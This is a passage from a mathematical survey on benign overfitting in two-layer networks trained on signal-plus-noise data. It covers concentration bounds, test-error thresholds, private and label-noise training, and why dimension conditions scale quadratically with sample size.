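After a single step, removing the term y_i ξ_i from w leaves a vector independent of ξ_i, so the Gaussian tail bound still applies to that vector. The figure of 890,000 comes from this argument. From the second step on, the argument fails because the slopes g_k depend on weights that already contain ξ_i, which makes the coefficient of every other noise vector depend on ξ_i too.

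### The good event

The standard remedy is to use probability only before training starts, to show that the good event, on which all the bounds from the previous sections hold, has high probability.

Kou and colleagues need seven lemmas for this, each with failure probability δ, so by the union bound their good event has probability at least 1 − 7δ, which is 0.93 for δ = 0.01. Replacing δ by δ/7 in every lemma raises this bound to 0.99 and adds log 7, or about 1.9, to each logarithm. The two lemmas that set the sizes in the running example would then require about 463 examples and 670 filters instead of 400 and 600. In the main theorem, this adjustment is absorbed into the unspecified constants.

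On the good event, the data and the initial weights satisfy certain inequalities, and the rest of the proof is a deterministic induction over the training steps. Suppose that the coefficients γ and ρ_i have stayed within certain ranges up to step t. The decomposition expresses ⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩ in terms of these coefficients and the inner products of ξ_i with the other noise vectors, with μ and with w(0). Those inner products stay fixed during training and are bounded on the good event. Together with the coefficients, these bounds determine the network's outputs up to a small error, and therefore also the slopes g_i and the next values of the coefficients. The induction step is complete if these values are still within the ranges.

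An initial bound on the number of active filters can stay useful during training. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to this number after the first step, but Kou and colleagues show that a filter that is active on the noise of an example with the same label as the filter stays active on that noise throughout training. The initial lower bound of 0.4m active filters therefore holds at every later step.

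The good event involves no weights other than the initial ones, so its probability does not depend on the number of training steps, and no union bound over time is needed. The condition on the dimension does include a factor of (log T*)², where T* is the maximum number of steps, but only because the proof caps each coefficient at 4 log T*.

Huang and colleagues prove a cap of this kind by considering the last step at which a coefficient was at most half the cap. Because the learning rate is small, the update at that step adds at most a quarter of the cap. From then on, the network fits the example so well that the slope of the loss on it is exponentially small, so even T* further steps add at most another quarter in total.

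In the one-step example, the overlaps of ξ_i with the other noise vectors largely cancelled. Later in training, the coefficients may depend on the noise in complicated ways, so the proof cannot rely on cancellation and adds up the absolute values instead, which gives a looser bound.

### Fresh noise at test time

The noise vector ξ in a new example was not used in training, so it is independent of the trained weights w, however long training lasted and however strongly w depends on the training noise. Given w, ⟨w, ξ⟩ is therefore exactly Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p‖w‖. In the one-step example, the response to a new noise vector is typically 20,000 in magnitude with either sign, compared with about a million, with the sign of the label, for a training noise vector.

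Now put the signal back, with no flipped labels, and let the linear classifier add its responses to the two patches. The first step from zero gives a multiple of

w = nμ + Σ_k y_k ξ_k.

On a new example, the signal contributes about n‖μ‖² in the correct direction, and the noise contributes a Gaussian variable with standard deviation about σ_p√(n²‖μ‖² + nσ_p²d). The classifier errs when the noise outweighs the signal. The table gives the results for the running example with d = 10⁶.

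| Signal length ‖μ‖ | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) | Signal response in standard deviations of the noise response | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.025 |
| 15 | 20.25 | 4.31 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 64 | 7.43 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The classifier fits all 400 training examples in every row. With ‖μ‖ = 5 it still gets almost a third of new examples wrong.

The second column is close to the square of the third, and the same quantity governs the trained network. To see why, suppose that a filter has memorized a constant fraction of the examples, each with a coefficient ρ_k of about R. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of the noise part of w is about

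Σ_k ρ_k²/‖ξ_k‖² ≈ nR²/(σ_p²d),

up to a constant factor. The spread of ⟨w, ξ⟩ is σ_p times the length, or about R√(n/d). The signal coefficient γ stays of order ‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) times the sum of the ρ_k, so it is about nR‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d). Dividing γ by the spread gives

√n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²√d).

The memorization level R cancels out. A Gaussian variable exceeds a large multiple z of its standard deviation with probability about exp(−z²/2), so the error should fall exponentially in n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). A larger sample helps because the signal contributions of n examples grow in proportion to n, while their noise contributions point in different directions and grow only like √n.

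This calculation leaves out the initial weights and the part of w along μ, which also contribute to the spread from fresh noise. Kou and colleagues' conditions keep both contributions to at most the same order as the noise part. For the part along μ, this requires d to be at least a constant times n‖μ‖²/σ_p². With a stronger signal, this part would dominate the spread, and the exponent would be of order ‖μ‖²/σ_p² instead. The lower bound that Frei and colleagues cite for the additive model contains the smaller of the same two quantities.

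### The threshold theorem

Kou and colleagues make this rigorous on both sides of a threshold. Let p be the probability that a label is wrong. Under their conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the initial weights, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen target. At that point,

if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_p⁴d)),

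if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

If training continues, both bounds remain valid up to step T*. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ are absolute but unspecified, so the theorem gives only the order of the threshold and leaves a gap between the two cases. In the appendix's restatement of the first condition, ‖μ‖² is a misprint for ‖μ‖⁴. In the paper's simulation with ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, which reached the lowest possible test error, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is 125.

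The proof of the upper bound needs more than the Gaussian tail bound, because the ReLU makes the network's response to noise a sum of non-Gaussian terms. An error on a new example requires the noise response of the filters for the wrong class, Σ_r φ(⟨w_r, ξ⟩), to exceed the signal response of the filters for the right one. When ξ moves by some distance, the noise response changes by at most L times that distance, where L is the sum of the lengths ‖w_r‖. For such functions of a Gaussian vector, a theorem in Vershynin's book bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by x or more:

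exp(−cx²/(σ_p²L²)).

The mean is σ_pL/√(2π), and the theorem needs the constant C₁ because the signal response must first exceed this mean. The proof uses no union bound over test examples because the test error is the probability of an error on one fresh example.

To prove the lower bound, Kou and colleagues shift the test noise by a vector v, a small multiple of the sum of the training noise vectors from one class. The filters have memorized these vectors, so even a small shift changes the noise response a lot. For any ξ, at least one of the four vectors ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v produces a noise response strong enough to override the signal. Below the threshold, v has length at most 0.06σ_p, and shifting a Gaussian vector by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. All four vectors are therefore about equally likely to produce such a response, and a fresh ξ does so with probability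 at least 0.22. The true label is independent of ξ, and for one of its two values the response favors the wrong label. The network's prediction therefore differs from the true label with probability at least 0.11. If p is small enough, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The location of the threshold depends on the activation function. With the ReLU, every active filter learns at the same rate, so the signal and noise coefficients keep a fixed ratio. With the squared ReLU of Huang and colleagues, both coefficients grow exponentially from small initial values, at rates proportional to n‖μ‖² for the signal and σ_p²d for the noise. The faster-growing one dominates, so the threshold is where these two quantities are equal. For the power q > 2 used by Cao and colleagues, the threshold is where n(‖μ‖/(σ_p√d))^q is of order 1. In the running example with d = 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms,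 the threshold signal length is 7 with the ReLU, 50 with its square and 136 with its cube.

### Gaussian noise injected at every step

The good event covers only the random quantities drawn before training starts. Some algorithms draw new random numbers at every step, and their analyses have to control these too.

One such algorithm is differentially private gradient descent. Training is differentially private if replacing one example hardly changes the distribution of the trained weights. To achieve this, the algorithm adds a fresh Gaussian vector b_s, with standard deviation σ_b in each coordinate, to each filter's gradient at every step s. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze it for the patch model in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*. Their decomposition of a filter after t steps has one extra term, −η Σ_{s<t} b_s.

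The injected vectors are independent of the data, so this part of a trained filter, unlike the rest, has a Gaussian inner product with each ξ_i once ξ_i is fixed. The inner products with μ over t steps sum to a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_b‖μ‖√t, and those with ξ_i to one with standard deviation of about σ_bσ_p√(dt). Shi and colleagues bound the sums with a version of Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones as long as each has mean zero given the past. The bounds are

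8σ_b‖μ‖√t · log²(32mt/δ) and 16σ_bσ_p√(dt) · log²(32mnt/δ).

The squared logarithms loosen the bound unnecessarily here, because the terms are independent Gaussians. With 600 filters per sign and 10,000 steps, the first bound is about 4,500 standard deviations. The Gaussian tail bound with a union bound over all filters and steps gives 6.6 standard deviations.

Shi and colleagues state these bounds for all t, but their proof takes the union bound only over filters and examples, so it covers one t at a time. Dividing δ among the steps as well would fix this and change only the constants. Lévy's inequality would give a tighter bound, because for sums of independent symmetric variables, the probability that any partial sum exceeds a level is at most twice the probability that the final sum does. A bound of order √T would then hold for all T steps with no log T term.

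To keep the accumulated noise below what the filters learn, Shi and colleagues require σ_b to be at most of order 1/(η max(‖μ‖, σ_p√d)√T), divided by a squared logarithm. The number of steps T tightens this limit mainly through the factor √T. Less noise per step weakens privacy, and each additional step weakens it further, so they stop training early.

Shi and colleagues also need the accumulated noise to be large enough. Their activation function is nearly flat close to zero and becomes linear above a threshold κ, so a filter with a small response to the signal hardly learns. The injected noise can move some filters past κ. For this, the largest inner product between the accumulated noise and the signal among the m filters must be at least σ_b‖μ‖√t/2 at every step t, with a similar bound for each noise vector. The probability that all m filters fall short decreases exponentially in m, but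 here the union bound also runs over the steps, so the condition becomes m ≥ C log(nT/δ). In the running example, the corresponding bound for the initial weights required 30 filters, and 10,000 steps would raise this to about 50.

This larger good event has probability at least 1 − 6δ. When it holds, private training with early stopping has a test error of at most 0.01 in a regime where ordinary gradient descent memorizes the noise and fails. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, ‖μ‖ = 1 and σ_p = 0.5, private training reached 95% test accuracy and ordinary training reached 75%.

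In *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) fix the overall privacy level instead of the noise per step. To keep that level over T steps, the noise in each step has to grow like √T. Accumulating the noise over t steps adds another factor of √t, so their bounds on the accumulated noise's inner products with the signal and the noise vectors grow like √(tT), or like T by the end of training. This limits the number of steps to a multiple of nε, where ε is the privacy budget (a smaller ε means stronger privacy). They conclude that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training. Shi and colleagues' contrary result is for a different activation function and an intermediate range of signal strengths.

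Ding and colleagues also use their good event to prove privacy. The noise the algorithm must add depends on how far one example can change the gradient, and they bound that change only on the good event. Their guarantee therefore holds with high probability over data from the patch model, whereas the usual definition of differential privacy requires a guarantee for every data set.

### Labels flipped at every step

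Huang and colleagues study a different kind of injected randomness. The original labels are all correct, but at every step the algorithm flips each one independently with probability p before computing the gradient. The signal coefficient γ depends on all the examples at once, so the proof needs the number of flips in each step to stay near its mean. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over T* steps show that the number of flips in each class stays between pn/4 and 3pn/4 at every step if

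n ≥ 8 log(8T*/δ)/p².

For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a single step would require about 5,300 examples, and 2,000 steps would require about 11,400. Most of the requirement comes from the factor 1/p². Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables uses the fact that flips are rare and would require only about 2,700 examples for 2,000 steps. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, with 200 examples, p = 0.1 and 2,000 steps, label noise still improved test accuracy.

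Each ρ_i depends on the flips of a single label, so averaging over examples does not help. Huang and colleagues instead average over time early in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, after t ≥ 2 log(4n/δ)/p² steps, each label has been flipped between pt/2 and 3pt/2 times. With 400 examples and p = 0.1, this takes about 2,400 steps. Here, more steps make the bound easier to satisfy.

Later, the effect of a flip depends on how well the network fits the example at that moment, so counting flips is not enough. If y_i f(x_i) = z, an unflipped label increases memorization with slope 1/(1 + e^z), and a flipped one reduces it with slope 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The two effects balance on average when e^z = (1 − p)/p, so z is about 2.2 for p = 0.1. When z is larger, memorization tends to fall.

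A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its current value. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a process is likely to rise. Huang and colleagues apply it to the memorization of each example, with a union bound over the steps of this second stage, and find that memorization stays within a constant of a fixed level. Accumulated Gaussian noise spreads out like √t because nothing pulls it back, whereas each flip of a well-fitted label pulls memorization back toward that level. Meanwhile, γ continues to grow exponentially. The training loss never approaches zero, but the test error falls to at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²), while ordinary gradient descent on the same data has a test error of at least 0.24.

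## How near-orthogonality leads to a dimension quadratic in the sample size

For 400 examples, about 3,700 dimensions are enough for every pair of noise vectors to be within six degrees of perpendicular. The theorems about training require far more dimensions because the remaining overlaps add up.

### Adding up the cross terms

By the signal-noise decomposition, the response ⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩ contains ρ_i with coefficient 1, along with the cross terms

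Σ_{k≠i} ρ_k ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖².

Write L for log(6n²/δ). In the lemma of Kou and colleagues, every inner product is at most 2σ_p²√(dL) and every squared length is at least σ_p²d/2, so each ratio is at most 4√(L/d). If no coefficient exceeds R in absolute value, the cross terms add up to at most 4(n − 1)R√(L/d). This total is below R when

d ≥ 16(n − 1)² log(6n²/δ).

In the running example, the required dimension is about 47 million. The number of cross terms grows like n, but each one shrinks only like 1/√d, so doubling the sample size quadruples the required dimension. Keeping the total below a tenth of R would take 4.7 billion dimensions, a hundred times as many.

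Much of the factor 16 comes from loose constants. In millions of dimensions, the squared lengths are all within 1% of σ_p²d, and the sharper bound on the inner products is close to σ_p²√(2dL). With these values, the factor falls from 16 to about 2, and 5.9 million dimensions are enough.

The logarithm enters because this argument treats all n − 1 overlaps as if they equaled the largest in the training set. On average, an overlap is only 0.80σ_p²√d in absolute value. Given ξ_i, its overlaps with the other noise vectors are independent, so the sum of their absolute values stays close to 0.80(n − 1)σ_p²√d. With this estimate, a little under 200,000 dimensions would keep all 400 sums below the smallest squared length. The required dimension then has no logarithmic factor when n is large, but it is still quadratic in n.

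Some proofs need d to grow only in proportion to n rather than n², which requires an argument that uses the signs of the overlaps. At d = 10⁶, the overlaps with one noise vector could add up to 3.4 million under the lemma's bound, more than three times the vector's squared length. In the one-step example of the previous section, most of the overlaps cancelled, so they lowered each inner product by at most about 110,000.

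### The loss-ratio induction

Chatterji and Long use this sum in a proof about training. They train a linear classifier whose weight vector v starts at zero, and the loss on example k is E_k = exp(−⟨v, z_k⟩), where z_k = y_k x_k. A gradient step with step size α adds α Σ_k E_k z_k to v. They show that, throughout training, no example's loss exceeds r times any other's, where r is a constant.

If a fraction f of the labels are wrong, the flipped examples account for at most rf of the total loss. The classifier keeps learning the signal as long as their share is below a quarter, which is guaranteed when f is below 1/(4r).

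On the good event, there is a constant c₁ ≥ 1 such that every ‖z_k‖² lies between d/c₁ and c₁d, and every inner product of two different examples is at most

B = c₁(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ)))

in absolute value. Now compare two examples, 1 and 2, and let A = E₁/E₂. One gradient step multiplies A by the exponential of

−α(‖z₁‖²E₁ − ‖z₂‖²E₂) − α Σ_{k≠1} ⟨z_k, z₁⟩E_k + α Σ_{k≠2} ⟨z_k, z₂⟩E_k.

The bracket contains each example's effect on its own loss, and the two sums contain the effects of all the other examples. If all the examples were exactly perpendicular, only the bracket would remain, and a larger loss would fall faster than a smaller one.

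The induction shows that A never exceeds 4c₁² for any pair. At the start every loss is 1, so every ratio is 1. Suppose the claim holds at step t.

If A is at most 2c₁², a single small step cannot double it. The total loss never exceeds its initial value n, so the exponent is at most αn(c₁d + 2B). The proof uses an α small enough to make this bound at most 1/8, and e^{1/8} is about 1.13.

If A is above 2c₁², the proof has to show that the ratio does not rise. The bracket is at least

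(dE₂/c₁)(A − c₁²) ≥ c₁dE₂,

which pulls the ratio down. The other examples can push it up by at most 2B Σ_k E_k, and this is where the sum over examples enters. By the induction hypothesis, each E_k is at most 4c₁²E₂, so the total loss is at most 4c₁²nE₂. The ratio therefore cannot rise if c₁d ≥ 8c₁²nB, or

d ≥ 8c₁²n(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))).

Two separate conditions guarantee this. The signal term requires d ≥ 16c₁²n‖μ‖². The noise term requires √d ≥ 16c₁²n√log(n/δ), which becomes d ≥ 256c₁⁴n² log(n/δ) after squaring. Up to constants, these are the conditions in the theorem. (The last step of the published proof cites d > C‖μ‖², a misprint for d > Cn‖μ‖².)

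The constants in this argument are very loose. Chatterji and Long's interval for the squared lengths makes c₁ at least 10, so the running example would need more than 4 × 10¹² dimensions. If the noise is Gaussian, the signal is short and the steps are very small, we can repeat the argument with squared lengths close to d. Every ratio then stays at or below 2 if d ≥ 32n² log(6n²/δ), which is about 94 million in the running example.

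The same two conditions, with different constants, ensure that the vector Σ_k z_k classifies every training example correctly. Chatterji and Long suspect that n² log(n/δ) can be improved, and they name the loss-ratio induction as the bottleneck.

Frei and colleagues extend the loss-ratio bound to a two-layer network by working with the gradients of the network's output. The gradient for example i contains one multiple of x_i for each neuron. The inner product of the gradients for examples i and k is ⟨x_i, x_k⟩ times the average, over the neurons, of the product of two activation slopes. For the smoothed leaky ReLU, every slope lies between a constant b > 0 and 1. The inner products of the gradients are therefore no larger in magnitude than those of the inputs, and the gradients' squared lengths are at least b² times those of the inputs. These bounds hold for any weights, and therefore throughout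 training.

Their version of the bound keeps the loss slopes g_i within a factor of 16c₁²/b² of each other. This bound is useless for the standard ReLU, which has b = 0, so Kou and colleagues instead have to count the filters active on each example.

### Why the signal also raises the dimension

The signal term in the induction comes from the ±‖μ‖² that the additive model puts into the inner product of any two examples. With the noise scale restored, it requires

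d ≥ Cn‖μ‖²/σ_p².

The condition is linear in n because, relative to the squared length, these overlaps shrink like 1/d rather than 1/√d. It is stricter than the quadratic condition when ‖μ‖² is above about σ_p²n log(n/δ). In the running example, this threshold corresponds to a signal length of about 65, ignoring constants.

The signal overlaps do not cancel as the noise overlaps do. Suppose that 40 of the 400 labels are flipped and d = 10⁶. After one step from zero, v is a multiple of Σ_k z_k. For a flipped example i, the inner product of this sum with z_i contains about 10⁶ from the example's own noise and −320‖μ‖² from the signal, because the 360 correctly labelled examples each contribute −‖μ‖² and the 40 flipped ones each contribute ‖μ‖². If ‖μ‖ is above about 56, the signal part is larger in magnitude, and the first step raises the loss on a typical flipped example.

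The flipped examples then gain influence as their losses grow relative to the others. If we ignore the noise overlaps and write n_c and n_f for the numbers of correctly labelled and flipped examples, both groups improve at the same rate when the loss on a flipped example is

(d + 2n_c‖μ‖²)/(d + 2n_f‖μ‖²)

times the loss on a correctly labelled one. At ‖μ‖ = 10, this ratio is 1.06. At ‖μ‖ = 60 it is 2.8, and for very strong signals it approaches n_c/n_f, which is 9 here. So no sharper concentration inequality could keep the losses nearly equal when n‖μ‖² is much larger than d.

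In the patch model, Kou and colleagues use the condition to keep the signal's contribution to the training outputs small. The signal coefficient γ of each filter is at most of order n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) times the cap on the memorization coefficients. Their conditions make this bound small enough that the signal changes the output on any training example by at most 0.25. A low training loss requires much larger outputs, so the network fits even its correctly labelled examples mainly by memorizing their noise, though it can still use the signal to classify new examples.

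The dimension condition also sets an upper limit on the signal length. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the threshold for benign overfitting is ‖μ‖ = σ_p(d/n)^{1/4}, and the dimension condition requires ‖μ‖ ≤ σ_p(d/n)^{1/2}. At d = 47 million, the theorem on benign overfitting therefore covers signal lengths from about 19 to 340.

Frei and colleagues use the same upper limit to show that their test error is the best possible, up to constants in the exponent. They attribute this step to their lower bound on ‖μ‖, but it follows from d ≥ Cn‖μ‖².

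### Where the factor (log T*)² comes from

The factor (log T*)² in Kou and colleagues' condition comes from their cap of 4 log T* on the coefficients, where T* is the maximum number of training steps. A union bound over the steps would only add log T* to the logarithm L. For T* = 10,000, this would raise L from 18.4 to 27.6 and the dimension by half, whereas the factor (log T*)² multiplies the dimension by 85.

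The cap is of the right order because memorization, ρ, grows at a rate proportional to e^{−ρ} and therefore increases like log t.

With every coefficient at most 4 log T*, the cross terms and the overlap with the signal together are at most

5n · 4 log T* · √(L/d).

Kou and colleagues require this to be at most 1/12. Squaring gives

d ≥ 57,600 n² (log T*)² log(6n²/δ),

which is about 1.4 × 10¹³ in the running example with 10,000 steps. Training for a million steps instead would multiply it by 2.25.

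The log T* factor remains even though ρ_i grows to the same order. It would cancel if the proof could accept an error proportional to ρ_i. But the slopes depend exponentially on the outputs, so keeping the ratio of two slopes within a constant factor requires an absolute error below a constant. With 10,000 steps, the coefficients are capped at about 37, and an error of 10% of that, or 3.7, would be enough to change a slope by a factor of 40.

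The condition from the signal contains only one factor of log T*, because the error there is proportional to 1/d and solving for d requires no squaring.

Chatterji and Long's condition contains no T*, although their training can go on indefinitely. Their induction compares the losses one step at a time, so each cross term contains an example's current loss instead of a coefficient accumulated since the start. The losses shrink together, so their common size cancels. The same is true of Frei and colleagues' bound. So (log T*)² comes from tracking accumulated coefficients, and near-orthogonality alone does not require it.

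### The conditions compared

In all these proofs, concentration makes the sum of the n − 1 normalized overlaps at most of order n√(log(n/δ)/d). The analysis of training determines how small this sum has to be. If it must be below some tolerance τ, the dimension must satisfy

d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ)/τ².

The table lists each condition on d and the tolerance it follows from. In the first two rows the noise scale is fixed, so σ_p does not appear.

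| Analysis | Model | Condition on the dimension d | Tolerance τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | Linear classifier | C max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)) | Constant |
| Frei and colleagues | Two-layer network, smoothed leaky ReLU | C max(n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)) | Constant |
| Kou and colleagues | Two-layer network, ReLU | C max(n‖μ‖² log T*/σ_p², n² log(nm/δ)(log T*)²) | Constant/log T* |
| Cao and colleagues | Two-layer network, cubed ReLU (q = 3) | m⁴n⁴, up to logarithms | 1/(m²n), up to logarithms |

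The width m enters Kou and colleagues' logarithm through the union bound over the initial filters. In Cao and colleagues' condition, it enters through the size of the initial weights. With a power q > 2, a filter with a small response learns slowly, so the early part of training depends on the initial responses to the signal and the noise. The larger of these is typically of order σ_0 max(σ_p√d, ‖μ‖). For q = 3, Cao and colleagues choose σ_0 so that, up to logarithms,

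n/√d ≤ σ_0 max(σ_p√d, ‖μ‖) ≤ 1/(m²n).

The lower limit matches the summed overlaps in size, so it keeps the initial responses from being smaller than the cross terms. The upper limit lets gradient descent reduce the training loss effectively. A σ_0 can satisfy both limits only if √d ≥ m²n², which means d ≥ m⁴n⁴.

For every q between 2 and 4, the same comparison reproduces their condition on the dimension, which is m²n⁴ at q = 4 and m⁸n⁶ at q = 2.5. The exponents grow without limit as q approaches 2. In the running example with q = 3, the overlaps account for a factor of n², or 160,000, and the limits on the initial weights account for the remaining factor of m⁴n², about 2 × 10¹⁶.

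### Assuming near-orthogonality from the start

Some recent analyses assume that the training inputs are perpendicular to within a given tolerance, rather than deriving this from a probability argument. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study how to remove the influence of one training example without retraining, using a single gradient step that increases the loss on that example.

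They assume that every squared input length is between 0.9 and 1.1 and that every inner product of two different inputs is at most φ in absolute value. For a linear classifier trained on n examples,

φ ≤ ε/(4n), with ε < 0.1.

For a two-layer ReLU network with K neurons,

φ ≤ ε/(4nK), with ε ≤ 0.01.

In the linear case, the weight vector after long training is close to a sum Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i with nonnegative multipliers λ_i. An ascent step of the right size removes the term for the unwanted example l, which changes the classifier's output on another example k by at most λ_l |⟨x_l, x_k⟩|. Melamed and colleagues show that the multipliers are at most a constant, so under the near-orthogonality assumption this change is of order ε/n. The remaining vector still nearly satisfies the conditions for a classifier retrained without example l.

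Even a small change in the network's weights can switch neurons on or off. The proof therefore compares the resulting network with a slightly corrected one, in which each neuron stays active on the same remaining examples as before. The correction is of order ε/(nK), which matches the stricter limit on the inner products.

For Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, Melamed and colleagues show that φ = 1.1 log(d)/√d holds with high probability. With 400 examples and ε close to 0.1, the linear condition would require d to be about 2 × 10¹¹. A network with 1,200 neurons and ε = 0.01 would require about 9 × 10¹⁹. These dimensions are so large partly because the bound uses log(d) where √(2 log(6n²/δ)) would suffice. With a failure probability δ of 0.01, that change would lower them to about 9 × 10⁹ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The tolerance accounts for the rest, since the condition for the network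 makes d grow like n²K².

The experiment uses a two-layer network trained on ten points in 1,000 dimensions, and step sizes far from the theorem's give worse results. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in magnitude, while the theorem would allow at most 0.00025 for ten examples, even with a single neuron. So if the ten points are random, the experiment is far outside the theorem's conditions.

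Melamed and colleagues also treat two Gaussian clusters with means ±μ, which is the additive model without flipped labels. They scale the noise to length 1 and take ‖μ‖ = d^{−α} for some α between 0 and 1/4. The inner products now contain ±‖μ‖², so d^{−2α} must be at most ε/(4nK). In the scaling used elsewhere in this section, this requirement becomes d ≥ 4nK‖μ‖²/ε, which is the condition the signal usually imposes with an extra factor of K. In this setting, they prove that both the original and the unlearned network classify new examples correctly with high probability.

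Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, go further and assume that the inputs are exactly orthonormal, so ⟨x_i, x_k⟩ is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. They study a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow on the squared loss. Without cross terms, the change in a neuron's response to x_i depends only on the error on example i, the neuron's output weight and whether the neuron is active on x_i. The examples still affect one another through the output weights, but the authors can analyze the whole course of training.

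As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the loss curve approaches a series of flat stretches separated by sudden drops. At each drop, one more neuron becomes active and the network fits all the remaining examples on which that neuron is active. Town and colleagues predict the times of the drops without training the network, and their predictions matched a simulation with six neurons and 64 inputs in 64 dimensions. The fitted network has a squared weight norm of order √n, within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

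Exact orthogonality requires only d ≥ n, but independent Gaussian vectors are exactly orthogonal with probability zero in every dimension. Town and colleagues call the assumption of exact orthogonality restrictive and note that it can sometimes be relaxed to random high-dimensional data, as Dana and colleagues do.

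## Whether the quadratic condition is necessary

Chatterji and Long suspected they did not need a dimension of order n² log(n/δ), and their simulations support this. In one, they fitted linear classifiers to 100 examples with ±1 features, a label-noise rate of 0.1 and at most 3,000 dimensions. Even with a constant of 1, their condition would require about 92,000 dimensions at δ = 0.01. Yet when the number of informative features grew slightly faster than √d, the test error approached the lowest possible value as the dimension increased.

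### What the sum of absolute values discards

Suppose a weight vector is a linear combination w = Σ_k c_k ξ_k of the noise vectors. Its inner products with the n noise vectors are the entries of Gc, where G is the n by n Gram matrix with entries ⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩. The diagonal entries of G are the squared lengths of the noise vectors, and the off-diagonal entries are their overlaps. The proofs in the previous section sum the absolute values of the overlaps in each row of G separately.

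In the one-step example, the overlaps largely cancelled because the coefficients were ±1 and independent of the noise. If the coefficients stayed that way throughout training, a dimension of order n log(n/δ) would be enough. But later coefficients depend on the noise, and for any one example i, setting c_k to the sign of ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩ prevents any cancellation. So no bound that covers every example and every choice of coefficients can improve on the sum of absolute values.

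Coefficients that are this bad for one example cannot be as bad for most of the others. Take 400 examples, d = 40,000 and σ_p = 1. With the worst coefficients between −1 and 1, the cross terms for a single example total about 64,000, well above its squared length of about 40,000. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular with squared length d, each response ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ would equal dc_i. A bound on the singular values of the noise matrix shows that, with probability at least 0.99, no choice of coefficients between −1 and 1 makes more than 24 of the 400 responses differ from dc_i by 40,000 or more.

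### Controlling every combination at once

Let Ξ be the n by d matrix whose rows are the noise vectors. Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G. The smallest and largest of them, s_min and s_max, satisfy

s_min‖c‖ ≤ ‖Σ_i c_i ξ_i‖ ≤ s_max‖c‖

for every coefficient vector c, including one that depends on the noise. For σ_p = 1 and any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t²/2),

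√d − √n − t ≤ s_min ≤ s_max ≤ √d + √n + t.

The largest singular value is the maximum of uᵀΞv over unit vectors u in n dimensions and v in d dimensions. Vershynin derives the upper bound by comparing uᵀΞv with ⟨g, u⟩ + ⟨h, v⟩, where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors. Between any two pairs (u, v), the second function changes at least as much in mean square as the first, so its maximum is at least as large on average by the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. That maximum is ‖g‖ + ‖h‖, which averages at most √n + √d. A related inequality of Gordon implies that s_min averages at least √d − √n.

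These are bounds on averages. Moving the matrix Ξ by a Euclidean distance r changes each singular value by at most r, so the theorem behind Kou and colleagues' test-error bound applies here too. Each singular value exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2), and the same holds below the mean. (Vershynin's version leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified.)

A union bound gives the same order. For a fixed unit vector c, the combination Σ_i c_i ξ_i is a standard Gaussian vector, so the chi-square bounds apply to its squared length. Controlling this squared length on a suitable grid of 9ⁿ unit vectors controls it for all unit vectors, up to a factor of two in the deviation. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about 2.2n, so a dimension of order n + log(1/δ) is enough. The union bound therefore does not explain why the earlier condition is quadratic.

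The grid argument needs about 113,000 dimensions to keep every eigenvalue of G between d/2 and 3d/2 in the running example. The sharper bound, with t = 3.26 for a failure probability of 0.01, needs only about 10,700. The table compares the eigenvalues with the row sums for n = 400.

| Dimension d | Typical sum of absolute overlaps in a row, divided by d | Range of all eigenvalues, divided by d |
|---|---|---|
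| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.07 to 3.01 |
| 10,700 | 3.1 | 0.60 to 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.86 to 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.05 |

At d = 10,700, the overlaps in a row sum to three times the squared length, so a proof based on row sums fails.

### The end of training for a linear classifier

We can calculate how unequal the coefficients become in the simple case of a linear classifier trained on noise alone, with labels independent of the noise. Gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, the shortest w with y_i⟨w, ξ_i⟩ ≥ 1 for every i. The shortest vector that satisfies all n conditions with equality has coefficients c = G⁻¹y. If every y_i c_i is positive, this vector is also the max-margin classifier.

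Rotating the n-dimensional space of coefficients does not change the distribution of Ξ, so the products y_i c_i scatter around a common value with a relative spread of about √(n/(d − n)). In the running example, 37,000 dimensions are enough to keep all 400 products within 50% of the common value. Late in training, the losses on the examples become proportional to the y_i c_i, so no loss ends up more than three times any other. The loss-ratio induction needed about 94 million dimensions to keep the ratio below two throughout training.

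This supports Chatterji and Long's suspicion, at least for the end of training, where a dimension of order n log(n/δ) is enough. The overlaps also largely cancel in the first step from zero. The calculation leaves out the signal and the steps in between.

### Benign overfitting with d proportional to n

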